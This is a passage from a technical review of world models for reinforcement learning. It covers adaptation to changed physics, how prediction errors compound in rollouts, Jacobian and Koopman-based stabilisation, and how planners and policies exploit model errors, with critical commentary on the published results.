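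$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|z_t - W_z u_t\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|u_t - W_u z_t\|^2$$

DALI can pass $u_t$ to Dreamer in two ways. Deep integration puts $u_t$ in the places where cRSSM has $c$. Shallow integration changes only the encoder:

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t, u_t)$$

In shallow integration, $u_t$ influences an imagined rollout only through its starting state. Röder and colleagues nevertheless found that this version performed consistently well and used it for their main results. They suggest that shallow integration makes the world model less sensitive to errors in $u_t$.

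They trained on Ball in Cup for 200,000 steps and on Walker Walk for 500,000, with ten runs per method. They also ran a test on a four-legged robot, using only state features. The table shows scores under physics outside the training range, on the same scale as before. The DALI column shows the score of the better DALI version on each task, which slightly favours DALI.

| Task | Input | DreamerV3, varied physics | Value added to observation | cRSSM | DALI |
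|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | Features | 0.20* | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball in Cup | Images | 0.14* | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker Walk | Features | 0.75* | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Walker Walk | Images | – | 0.777 | – | 0.758 |
| Quadruped Walk | Features | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.389 |

\* Calculated from the percentage gains in the paper. It shows the scores marked with a dash only in a chart.

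DALI's largest reported gain, 96.4%, is on Ball in Cup with images, where the score rose from about 0.14 to 0.27. That is still only about a quarter of the way from random play to expert play. On Walker Walk with images, the agent that received the true parameter did slightly better than DALI. But the same method scored only 0.635 to 0.733 on this task in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, so the differences between the studies are larger than its lead over DALI.

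On Ball in Cup, DALI beat agents that received the exact parameter. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents overfitted to the training values. A gravity of 19.6 is an unfamiliar input for them, whereas DALI's context encoder could represent the unusually fast motion with numbers close to those for the strongest gravity in training, which would give an imperfect but usable estimate. The study does not test this explanation.

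The paper also presents a theorem as proof that, under deep integration, the agent's memory retains more information about the context in DALI than in DreamerV3, but the inequality allows DALI to retain slightly less. The proof also contains an error. It correctly states that processing $u_t$ cannot add information about the context. It follows that the memory leaves at least as much uncertainty about the context as $u_t$ does, but the proof assumes that it leaves no more. The evidence for DALI therefore comes from the experiments.

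### Changing gravity in imagination

Röder and colleagues also tested what the eight numbers represent. They changed one number at a time by one standard deviation, generated 2,500 pairs of imagined rollouts, and trained classifiers to tell the changed rollouts from the originals. On Ball in Cup, the sixth number had the most recognisable effect. When they changed it and let the ball swing freely, the imagined ball moved faster and hung from a shorter string.

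Gravity and string length may share a number because they have similar effects. For small swings, a pendulum's period is $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, so halving the length $L$ has the same effect on timing as doubling the gravity $g$. The rollouts changed in a physically sensible direction, but the researchers did not compare them with a simulator set to the corresponding gravity and length, so it is unclear whether they changed by the right amount.

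### Remembering what happened in earlier episodes

Research on how image-based world models handle changed physics grew quickly in 2026, but most of it concerns JEPA planners. The recent test suites that Pinon and colleagues list range from two conditions in AdaJEPA to 60 in PhysiCalWorld, and their own has 82. Dreamer agents that learn from images still have little evidence behind them, as the two studies above together cover only three image-based tasks.

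LeMémoire adds a memory to the JEPA planner LeWM. After each action, the memory stores the recent latent states and actions, the result, and the error that a model of the normal physics made in predicting it. A reader network summarises the memory in a 16-number code, which the dynamics model uses as an extra input. The network weights stay fixed, so the tests are still zero-shot. However, the memory carries over between episodes, and the agent may already have spent many episodes in the new physics.

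The main tests changed friction, damping, inertia, motor strength and delay, and remapped commands. Each Push-T condition had 150 episodes. "Unseen kinds" in the table are changes that never occurred in training, such as a tilted tabletop.

| Push-T success rate | In range | Out of range | Unseen kinds | Several changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, normal physics only | 64.9% | 54.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% |
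| LeWM, varied physics, no memory | 56.3% | 50.3% | 66.5% | 32.0% |
| With test-time training (AdaJEPA) | 55.0% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 30.0% |
| LeMémoire, memory cleared every episode | 67.9% | 59.8% | 75.2% | 42.0% |
| LeMémoire, memory from other physics | 58.1% | 60.9% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| LeMémoire | 86.3% | 72.3% | 84.5% | 53.2% |

Training LeWM on varied physics without a memory made it worse, as expected from the averaging argument. The same kind of training helped Dreamer, possibly because Dreamer's memory spans the whole episode, while LeWM uses only three recent latent states. AdaJEPA, which keeps adjusting the model's weights during the test, did not help on Push-T.

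One episode of experience provided most of the benefit. In four environments with altered commands or pushing strength, the typical error in predicting where a push would leave the block fell from 31 pixels with an empty memory to 12 pixels after one episode and 10 pixels after 150 episodes.

The advantage was smaller when Pinon and colleagues built LeMémoire on another JEPA model. LeMémoire's out-of-range success rate on Push-T was then 66.9%, compared with 66.2% for the original model. On the cube task with LeWM, AdaJEPA did better than LeMémoire under unseen kinds of change, succeeding 66.2% of the time compared with 61.4%. Imitation learning without a world model had the highest success rate on that task inside the training range, at 93.9%.

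### Better predictions do not always improve control

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a world model observed transitions from the new environment before it plans. One of their tests, MechanismGrid, is a simple grid in which hidden rules change how commands move the agent. The model sees only images and actions. It trains on one rule at a time and then encounters unfamiliar pairs of rules.

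With 256 example transitions, the model predicted the next state correctly 69.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% without examples. Navigation success rose from 7.7% to 42.3%. Examples from a different map worked nearly as well if the rules matched, while examples from the same map with the wrong rules cut navigation success to 2.4%. The model was therefore using the effects of actions in the examples, not just recognising the scene.

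More training compute improved the accuracy of these predictions, but not always navigation. The examples raised navigation success by a peak of 45.9 percentage points at a smaller budget, but by 26.6 at the largest. The decline remained when the researchers gave the planner the true distances to the goal, so poor distance estimates cannot fully explain it. Prediction errors in the latent space had also begun to rise for the unfamiliar pairs, while they fell on the training rules.

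### Does accurate prediction mean a model has learned the laws?

Studies of planetary orbits distinguish more clearly between predicting accurately and learning the physical law, though they use sequence models that receive coordinates and take no actions. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

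They then trained it further to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its answers. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on a single mass. With a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the transformer's design caused part of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own learned vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers continuous coordinates and varied the number of past positions in the input.

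Given 100 past positions, the transformer represented the shape of the orbital ellipse. Linear probes on its internal activations recovered the ellipse's parameters with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. Given two positions, the $R^2$ for force rose to about 0.999 and the $R^2$ for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The researchers call the first model Keplerian, after Kepler's geometric description of orbits, and the second Newtonian, after Newton's laws of force.

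Newton's law explains why two positions have this effect. If $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the planet's position and $\Delta$ a short time step, then approximately

$$\mathbf{y}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{y}_{t-1} - \Delta^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf{y}_t}{\|\mathbf{y}_t\|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last is the sun's pull, whose strength is $GM$. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so it has to compute the pull. But the model with the longer history predicted more accurately, so choosing a model by prediction error alone would have favoured the one that represented the pull less precisely.

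Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model. They speculate that a model of the underlying mechanism should generalise better to radically new situations, but they did not test this by changing the physics. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu points out that people can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations.

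There is also reason to doubt that the Newtonian transformer would cope with changed physics. All its training orbits had $GM = 1$. If the sun became heavier, the model could not detect the change from two positions, because measuring how strongly the path bends requires a third. The short history that led the model to represent the force would therefore also prevent it from inferring a new strength. DALI and LeMémoire depend on longer histories for this reason.

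Another weakness of probes is that they can recover information that the network does not use. Pinon and colleagues tested for this in LeMémoire. A linear probe could recover damping, pushing strength and command delay from the memory code to some extent, but not friction. They then replaced the code for normal physics with one for altered physics, keeping the scene and actions the same. In three altered environments, this more than halved the error in predicting where a push would end. The dynamics model therefore uses the code, which is evidence that it has learned how some parameters affect motion, but not that it has learned a general law.

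### Testing whether an agent can learn new rules

An agent can do well on a test that only changes gravity by estimating one number in an otherwise familiar system. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose a harder test using "novel games", whose rules, object properties or goals would be unknown at the start or change during play. The agent would have to discover them through limited interaction. They exclude games that differ from familiar ones only in their parameters.

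By that standard, the CartPole, Walker and Ball in Cup tests are too narrow. MechanismGrid comes somewhat closer, but its new rule pairs combine familiar rules. In a related test, Yan and colleagues held out one rule entirely, a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Examples improved overall accuracy, but the model often predicted that the agent would pass through the gate.

Ying and colleagues also want tests to measure how quickly an agent builds and revises its model, as well as its final score. LeMémoire's fall in prediction error after one episode is a simple measure of this speed. Most scores for DALI and cRSSM are averages over whole episodes, so they do not show whether an agent worked out the new gravity after ten steps or never did.

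## How do small prediction errors grow, and what happens outside the training data?

Even in familiar physics, a world model's predictions are slightly wrong, and each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. Suppose each step multiplies an existing error by 1.1. After 15 steps, the length of a DreamerV3 rollout, the error is $1.1^{15} \approx 4.2$ times its original size. If each step multiplies it by 0.9 instead, it shrinks to about a fifth.

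The multiplier comes from the slope of the dynamics model. If the latent state were a single number with $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$, a small error $e_t$ would become roughly $f'(s_t)\,e_t$ one step later. For a vector, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input:

$$e_{t+1} \approx J_t\,e_t, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_t}$$

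A Jacobian can stretch errors in one direction and shrink them in another. Some stretching correctly reflects the real dynamics. For example, a pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it tilts, so even a perfect model would turn a small error in the pole's angle into a large one.

Each step also adds a fresh error. If the fresh error is at most $\delta$ and the multiplier is $\kappa$, the total after $H$ steps is at most

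$$\kappa^H e_0 + \delta\,\frac{\kappa^H - 1}{\kappa - 1}$$

With no initial error, the accumulated error after 15 steps can reach 31.8 times the fresh error per step when $\kappa = 1.1$. When $\kappa = 0.9$, it can reach 7.9 times the fresh error, and it never exceeds 10 times however long the rollout lasts. When $\kappa = 1$, the fraction becomes $H$, so the accumulated error can reach 15 times the fresh error.

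### Random and biased encoder errors

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that start in the encoder. It argues that small random errors during training can make an agent more robust, while errors biased in one direction can make training unstable.

They describe a Dreamer-style model as if it ran in continuous time. Let $y_t$ collect the encoder's output, the memory, the predicted latent state and the decoded image. It follows a stochastic differential equation:

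$$dy_t = \big(g + \varepsilon\,\sigma\big)\,dt + \sum_i \big(\bar{g}_i + \varepsilon\,\bar{\sigma}_i\big)\,dB^i_t$$

The $dt$ part, called the drift, moves the state in a definite direction. The $dB$ part, called the diffusion, adds random jitter from Brownian motion, whose steps average zero. The functions $g$ and $\bar{g}_i$ describe the model without encoder error, $\sigma$ and $\bar{\sigma}_i$ describe the error, and $\varepsilon$ sets its size. If $\sigma = 0$, the error has zero drift and adds only jitter.

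A one-dimensional version shows why jitter might help. Let $L$ be the training loss and $e$ a small error in $y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(y+e)] \approx L(y) + L'(y)\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(y)\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]$$

If $e$ averages zero, the middle term vanishes and the last one acts as a penalty on curvature. If two solutions have the same loss without errors but curvatures of 1 and 100, an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss of the first and 0.5 to the loss of the second. Training then favours the flatter solution, where a disturbance at test time also does less harm. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because the loss function does not explicitly include the penalty.

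If the error is biased, the middle term is no longer zero. With a slope of 1 and an average error of 0.1, the term is 0.1, which is 20 times the curvature penalty at the flatter solution. Its sign depends on the direction of the slope, so training shifts the solution to offset the bias and may not make the solution any flatter.

Fang and colleagues' theorem for errors with zero drift has the same form:

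$$\mathbb{E}L(y^\varepsilon_t) = \mathbb{E}L(y^0_t) + \varepsilon P + \varepsilon^2\big(Q + \tfrac{1}{2}S\big) + O(\varepsilon^3)$$

$S$ contains the curvature and cannot be negative if the loss is convex. $P$ and $Q$ can each be positive or negative, and they appear because the error can be correlated with the model's own randomness. Errors with drift add further terms, which can also have either sign.

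The theorem supports the claim less firmly than the one-dimensional version does. For a very small error, $\varepsilon P$ outweighs $\varepsilon^2 S$ unless $P$ is zero. The curvature in $S$ also describes how the loss changes with the latent state, whereas the evidence that Fang and colleagues cite for the benefits of "wide minima" concerns how the loss changes with the network's weights.

The favourable case also differs from the appearance shifts covered earlier, because a lasting change such as a new background is much more like a biased error than like jitter.

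### From the rollout bound to a penalty

Fang and colleagues next consider an imagined rollout whose starting state contains an error of average size $\delta$. Let $d$ be the expected value of the largest squared distance between this rollout and an error-free one. For small $\delta$, they prove that

$$d \le C\,\delta\,\big(e^{A_h + A_z + B_h} + e^{\bar{B}_h}\big) + \text{terms in } \delta^2 \text{ and above}$$

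$A_h$ and $A_z$ grow with the squared norms of the sequence model's Jacobians with respect to the memory and the random part of the latent state, respectively. $B_h$ and $\bar{B}_h$ grow with the squared Jacobian norms of the dynamics predictor's mean and spread. The constant $C$ depends on the rollout length. The second-order terms also depend on the curvature of the networks.

Since every leading term grows with a Jacobian norm, the researchers add that norm to the loss:

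$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{dyn}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \lambda\,\|J_\theta\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the sequence model, the implementation estimates this norm with a single random projection, which avoids computing the whole matrix. Most experiments use $\lambda = 0.01$.

The norm is only a rough guide to how errors grow. The memory in these experiments has 200 numbers. A model that copies all of them unchanged has a norm of about 14.1, although its errors do not grow. A model that halves 199 of them and doubles the last has a norm of only 7.3, but an error in the last number doubles at every step. The penalty would be lower for the second model, even though that model also loses most of the information in its memory. The continuous-time bound has a related weakness, because $dy = -y\,dt$ and $dy = y\,dt$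 have equal Jacobian norms, although errors shrink in the first and grow exponentially in the second. The bound is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it does not guarantee that the penalty will help.

### Results for noise, rotation, masking and gravity

Fang and colleagues added the penalty to DreamerV2 and trained it with clean images and normal gravity on a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. At test time they added Gaussian noise to all or a randomly chosen part of the image, rotated the image, or weakened gravity from 9.8 to as little as 2. The table gives the average return over five trials.

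| Test condition | Walker, DreamerV2 | Walker, with penalty | Quadruped, DreamerV2 | Quadruped, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 967 | 967 | 968 | 972 |
| Noise everywhere, variance 0.35 | 616 | 742 | 207 | 270 |
| Noise everywhere, variance 0.5 | 333 | 619 | 194 | 242 |
| Rotation by 20° | 392 | 424 | 681 | 788 |
| Rotation by 30° | 198 | 226 | 389 | 611 |
| Noise on 50% of the image | 583 | 726 | 222 | 322 |
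| Noise on 75% of the image | 447 | 685 | 170 | 305 |
| Gravity 6 | 750 | 906 | 875 | 753 |
| Gravity 4 | 663 | 755 | 519 | 543 |
| Gravity 2 | 381 | 679 | 329 | 401 |

The penalty does not lower the score in the training conditions, and the penalised version leads in 17 of the 18 changed ones. The exception is the quadruped at a gravity of 6, where it scores 122 points less than plain DreamerV2. In the appendix, DreamerV2 also scores higher when noise covers only 25% of the walker's image (930 against 883). Even where the penalised version leads, it can perform poorly. Its quadruped loses nearly three-quarters of its return under the milder noise.

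The penalty helped with more kinds of image change, but training on altered images helped more when the researchers knew which change to expect. A walker trained on images rotated by 10° scored 695 at 20° and 425 at 30°, compared with 424 and 226 for the penalised agent. But it scored only 286 under noise with a variance of 0.35, less than half of plain DreamerV2's score, and its return on unaltered images fell to 860.

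### Gaps between the theory and the tests

Five trials are few, and the paper does not specify whether they are separate training runs or repeated tests of one agent. Some gains are clearly larger than chance, such as the walker's 239 points with noise on 75% of the image. Others could be due to chance, such as the quadruped's 107-point lead at a 20° rotation, which is only about 1.4 standard errors. The paper gives no standard deviations for the gravity results.

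Some of the walker's noise scores also differ between the appendix and the main table. In the appendix, the 11 baseline averages for noise over the whole image are identical to those for noise over part of it, which suggests a copying mistake. DreamerV2's averages are 563 and 412 in the appendix but 616 and 333 in the main table. The penalty scores highest on either set of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

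The theory also assumes errors close to zero, smooth functions, and random variables that are Gaussian given the network's outputs. Fang and colleagues justify the first assumption by proving that a suitable convolutional encoder can make its error as small as desired. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds such an encoder, or that its error stays small on a rotated image. DreamerV2's standard latent state consists of categorical variables, and the listed settings don't include a switch to Gaussian ones. Categorical variables also jump between codes, whereas the theorems describe smooth changes.

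The evidence that random error helps is the weakest part of the argument. The researchers compared batch sizes because smaller batches give noisier gradients, which they expected to act like latent errors. A batch size of 32 had the highest return in five of six tests with altered images. In one of those tests it scored 655, against 217 for a batch size of 8 and 120 for 64. But batch size also changes how much data each update uses and how well the agent learns overall. The comparison includes no scores on unaltered images, so the agent trained with a batch size of 64 might have walked worse on those too. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly, because gradient noise disturbs the weights during training and the theorem is about errors in the latent state.

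Fang and colleagues found that adding errors directly to the latent state did harm. With zero-mean noise of variance 5, the walker agent trained without the penalty had a return of 43 after 600,000 steps, compared with 966 for the agent trained with it. With biased noise, whose mean and variance both varied between 0 and 5, the returns were 495 without the penalty and 912 with it. This is strong evidence that the penalty protects training from a noisy encoder. It does not support the idea that zero-mean noise is helpful and biased noise is not, since the unpenalised agent did far worse with zero-mean noise, although the variances were not matched. Testing the central claim would require comparing no added error with several small levels of zero-mean error, while holding everything else constant.

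### Model exploitation

An agent that optimises its behaviour in the model also selects for errors that make returns look too high. Suppose 300 action sequences are equally good, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. A planner that picks the sequence with the highest estimate picks the one with the largest overestimate, which is about 29 points on average.

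Model exploitation occurs when a policy or planner chooses actions that look good only because the model predicts their outcomes incorrectly. Zidan and colleagues describe it as a policy adapting to flaws in the model instead of to the environment. The problem is worst far from the training data, where training has not corrected the model's predictions. *CriticJEPA* (2026), a paper on planning with JEPA models, compares the resulting actions to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier give wrong answers.

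*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem as a disagreement about ranking. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$ its return in the model. The model is exploitable if two policies exist such that

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

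If two gaits earn returns of 900 and 850 but the model predicts 870 and 880, training in the model favours the worse gait, even though each prediction is off by only 30. Conversely, a model that predicts half the true return for every policy still ranks all policies correctly and is not exploitable.

The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. For example, among policies that can change over time, a model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or assigns them all the same return. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions. They show that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will be serious. Under a relaxed definition of exploitation that tolerates small misrankings, the paper also derives a safe horizon, a rollout length within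 which the model cannot be exploited.

### Planners that search for too long

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured exploitation in published image-based world models, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. The planner used the cross-entropy method, with 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds. Normally only the final plan is used, but they ran the plan from every round in the simulator, always from the same starting point.

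On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, so the later rounds were finding plans that scored better under the model but worked less often.

The adversarial rate is the share of previously solved problems that the final plan fails. It was 52% on Wall, 16% for LeWorldModel on a cube task and 7% on another two-room task. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less. DINO-WM's rate on Push-T was zero, so a long search does not always lose the solutions it found earlier.

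Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but had no effect on the cube task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Scores based on the model's predictions hardly distinguished failing plans from working ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall, and the best novelty score on either task was 0.63. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked normal, which fits the weak link between prediction error and success that Maes and colleagues found on Push-T.

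Tian and colleagues' remedy checks the predicted states against the planned actions. A small network estimates the movement between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty if this estimate does not match the actions in the plan. These models predict one state for every five actions, and many combinations of five actions lead to the same place, so the network estimates only their sum.

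With this check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer on the models tested. On the cube task, success rose from 70% to 81% even when the planner could replan along the way, so replanning alone does not remove the problem. However, part of the Wall result is due to an unusual flaw in the released training data, which contain position labels that disagree with the images. The failing plans relied on the resulting errors. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels gave 82% success without the check.

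### Policies trained in a frozen model

An agent that keeps acting in the environment can correct such errors with new data, which an agent limited to a fixed set of recordings cannot collect. TD-MPC2 failed on Push-T with only the expert's recordings, which is consistent with this. Dreamer 4 succeeded offline with a penalty that kept its policy close to the recorded behaviour.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* tests how much this correction matters. The researchers trained five world-model agents in the usual way, froze each agent's world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They tested both the original and new policies in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

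| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

In the 26 games of Atari 100k, the new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. DIAMOND needed too much compute to test on the full set. Each agent had only one training run, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

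When another policy controlled the frozen Pong models, the ball vanished, reversed direction in mid-air or interacted wrongly with the paddle. An agent can evidently learn to play well with a model that is accurate only near its current behaviour. The researchers suggest that such a model mainly supplies extra examples close to the agent's latest real experience. To test this, they froze models partway through training while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, and Simulus did not get worse. Continually correcting the model therefore explains only part of the gap.

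These results mix model exploitation with plain inaccuracy. A policy trained in a game without a visible ball may fail even if it never exploited an error. In a separate experiment, giving extra weight to the ball in the reconstruction loss improved policies trained in the frozen models of four of the five agents, which suggests that inaccuracy is one cause. DreamerV3's average score over three training runs rose from −19.2 to −13.4, which is still a heavy defeat.

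### Shorter rollouts and uncertainty penalties

Remedies for compounding error and exploitation differ in what they limit, and several have had little or no testing on images. Two recent remedies modify DreamerV3. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) varies how much of each rollout the agent uses, and *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the dynamics model.

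| Remedy | What it limits | Input in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts (MBPO) | The number of predicted steps | State features |
| Uncertainty penalties (MOPO, MOReL) | Predicted rewards where the model is unsure | State features |
| Density-guided boundaries | The part of each rollout that counts | State features; images only in Pong |
| Koopman Dreamer | The growth of errors in the memory | State features and laser distance readings |
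| Jacobian penalty | The sensitivity of the sequence model | Images |
| Check on planned actions | Plans that do not match their predicted states | Images |

MBPO, from 2019, starts short rollouts from states in real experience, as Dreamer does. If an error grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step, shortening the rollout from 15 steps to five reduces its total growth from 4.2 times to 1.6 times. The critic then has to estimate all rewards after the fifth step, so a poor critic can cancel the gain.

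MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, deal with fixed datasets. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 with uncertainty 8 for a strange leap, and a reward of 6 with uncertainty 1 for an ordinary step. With $\lambda = 1$, the leap is worth 2 and the step is worth 5. MOReL is stricter. It classifies transitions as known or unknown, and every unknown one leads to a penalised state that the agent cannot leave.

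Both methods depend on an uncertainty estimate that is high where the model is wrong. They can also make an agent too cautious, because a surprising action may be a good one. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, argues that short rollouts and uncertainty penalties in general keep the agent where its model is reliable, but make it miss improvements that lie beyond its data.

### Density-guided boundaries

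Gupta and Lee let each rollout determine where to stop relying on the model. They change the $\lambda$-return from DreamerV3 by adding a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$R^g_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big((1-\lambda g_{t+1})\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda g_{t+1}R^g_{t+1}\Big)$$

With a gate of 1, this is the ordinary return. With a gate of 0, the agent uses the critic's estimate for the next state and ignores all later predictions. A hard gate switches from 1 to 0 once, while a soft gate gradually reduces the influence of later steps. States beyond a boundary also count less, or not at all, in training the actor and critic.

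To set the gates, two extra networks learn from the latent states of real experience. One predicts how the latent state changes from step to step. The other learns to remove noise from latent states, which indicates the direction in which they become more typical. Together they define a vector field in the latent space. The method calculates the field's divergence, the sum of the diagonal entries of its Jacobian, at each imagined state. Positive divergence means that neighbouring points spread apart and their density falls. A running total starts at zero and subtracts the divergence at each step, with a limit of 200 per step in the threshold tests. The hard gate closes when the total drops below a threshold, such as −900.

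Gupta and Lee acknowledge that the total is a rough signal. The arrows don't generate the rollout, so the total isn't the probability of the imagined path. The total also always starts at zero, so it can't be used to detect that a rollout began in an unfamiliar state.

The table shows average returns near the end of training, over ten runs each.

| Task | Input | DreamerV3 | Hard gate | Soft gate |
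|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | Features | 946 | 944 | 951 |
| Walker Run | Features | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Cheetah Run | Features | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger Turn Hard | Features | 822 | 924 | 825 |
| Pong | Images | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

The gates help on three of the four control tasks, though the soft gate barely helps on Finger Turn Hard. In Pong, the only task with images, the unmodified agent already scores close to the maximum of 21, so the gates could hardly have raised the final score.

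One control experiment suggests that the choice of boundary accounts for only a small part of the gain on Cheetah Run, although the paper's conclusion attributes the improvement to that choice. In this control, the researchers trained both extra networks but left the noise-removing one out of the divergence. The running total then never reached the threshold, so the agent used its full rollouts. It still averaged 798 late in training, compared with 832 for the agent whose gates did close and 653 for plain DreamerV3 in the main comparison. The extra networks cannot send gradients into the world model, but they share its optimiser and its limit on gradient size, which may change how it trains.

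### Keeping the multiplier near one

Koopman Dreamer limits the growth of errors through the design of its memory. Koopman theory describes how a nonlinear system can follow linear rules in suitably chosen coordinates. Li and colleagues split the deterministic memory into pairs of numbers, and each step rotates a pair by an angle $\theta_i$ and scales it by a factor $\rho_i$:

$$h^{(1)}_{\text{new}} = \rho_i\big(h^{(1)}\cos\theta_i - h^{(2)}\sin\theta_i\big), \qquad h^{(2)}_{\text{new}} = \rho_i\big(h^{(1)}\sin\theta_i + h^{(2)}\cos\theta_i\big)$$

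Rotation suits repeating movements such as a walking cycle. Rotation does not change the size of an error, so only $\rho_i$ makes the error grow or shrink. The model learns each $\rho_i$ within set limits, for example 0.85 to 0.95. Other terms add the effects of actions and of the random part of the latent state.

The largest scaling factor, called the spectral radius ($\rho$), acts like the multiplier in the worked example, but the effect of an action can also depend on the memory, which adds to the multiplier. Li and colleagues measure this dependence with $L$ and prove the error bound at the start of this section with $\kappa = \rho + L$. Limiting $\rho$ alone therefore does not guarantee stability. If $\rho$ is 0.95 and $L$ is 0.1, $\kappa$ is 1.05 and errors can still grow by 5% per step.

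A small radius also erases information. At a radius of 0.95, the rotation and scaling alone would leave half of a remembered value after about 14 steps and less than 1% after 100. The researchers measured this trade-off on a simulated drone that flies through a forest of pillars. They trained six versions with different upper limits on the radius and compared 64-step predictions. The version with the smallest learned radius, 0.849, had the lowest error in the latent state, partly because the strong damping removed information that the agent needed. A radius of 0.881 gave the best predictions of distances and velocity, and 0.943 gave the best predictions of reward. When the radius exceeded 1, at 1.026, the squared error in the latent state was 2.27, compared with 0.05 at 0.943.

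On nine Control Suite tasks with state features, Koopman Dreamer beat DreamerV3's published scores on all but Walker Run, where its return was 572 compared with 656 for DreamerV3. Its return was 292 compared with 132 on Acrobot, and 859 compared with 650 on Hopper Stand. In the forest, its drone reached the target in 73.8% of 240 flights, compared with 53.8% for DreamerV3. The forest comparison used only one trained agent per method.

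The constraint on the radius does not explain that success rate. In a separate test of 80 flights, the drone succeeded 57 times with the constraint and 58 times without it. Removing it did increase prediction errors, lower the average return from 164 to 130 and make the controls jerkier. Removing the term that lets an action's effect depend on the memory cut successes to seven. Better long-range predictions and a higher success rate therefore came largely from different parts of the design. Li and colleagues did not test camera images or changed physics, so the method's value for visual generalisation is still unknown.

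### Collecting the missing data

All of these remedies leave the model's errors in place and limit the damage. The alternative is to find where the model is wrong and gather data there. Hansen and Wang (2026) did this in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, using a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4. They trained it on video from 200 simulated control tasks and games, and kept ten more for testing.

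One study distinguishes three kinds of failure, which it calls hallucinations because the video still looks plausible. The image encoder and decoder may turn an unfamiliar maze into one from training before any prediction begins. The dynamics model may ignore the agent's actions. A long rollout may also produce an impossible event, such as a Pong ball reappearing in play after a point. In the tasks the study mapped, encoder and decoder errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse, especially around the edges of the visited region.

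Three signals predict these failures without extra training. The simplest decodes a predicted latent state $\hat{z}$ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the change:

$$u_r = \big\|\hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z}))\big\|$$

The other two signals measure how much a prediction changes while the model generates it and how much predictions differ between random seeds. The researchers divide each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, since busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, all three signals rose with the actual error.

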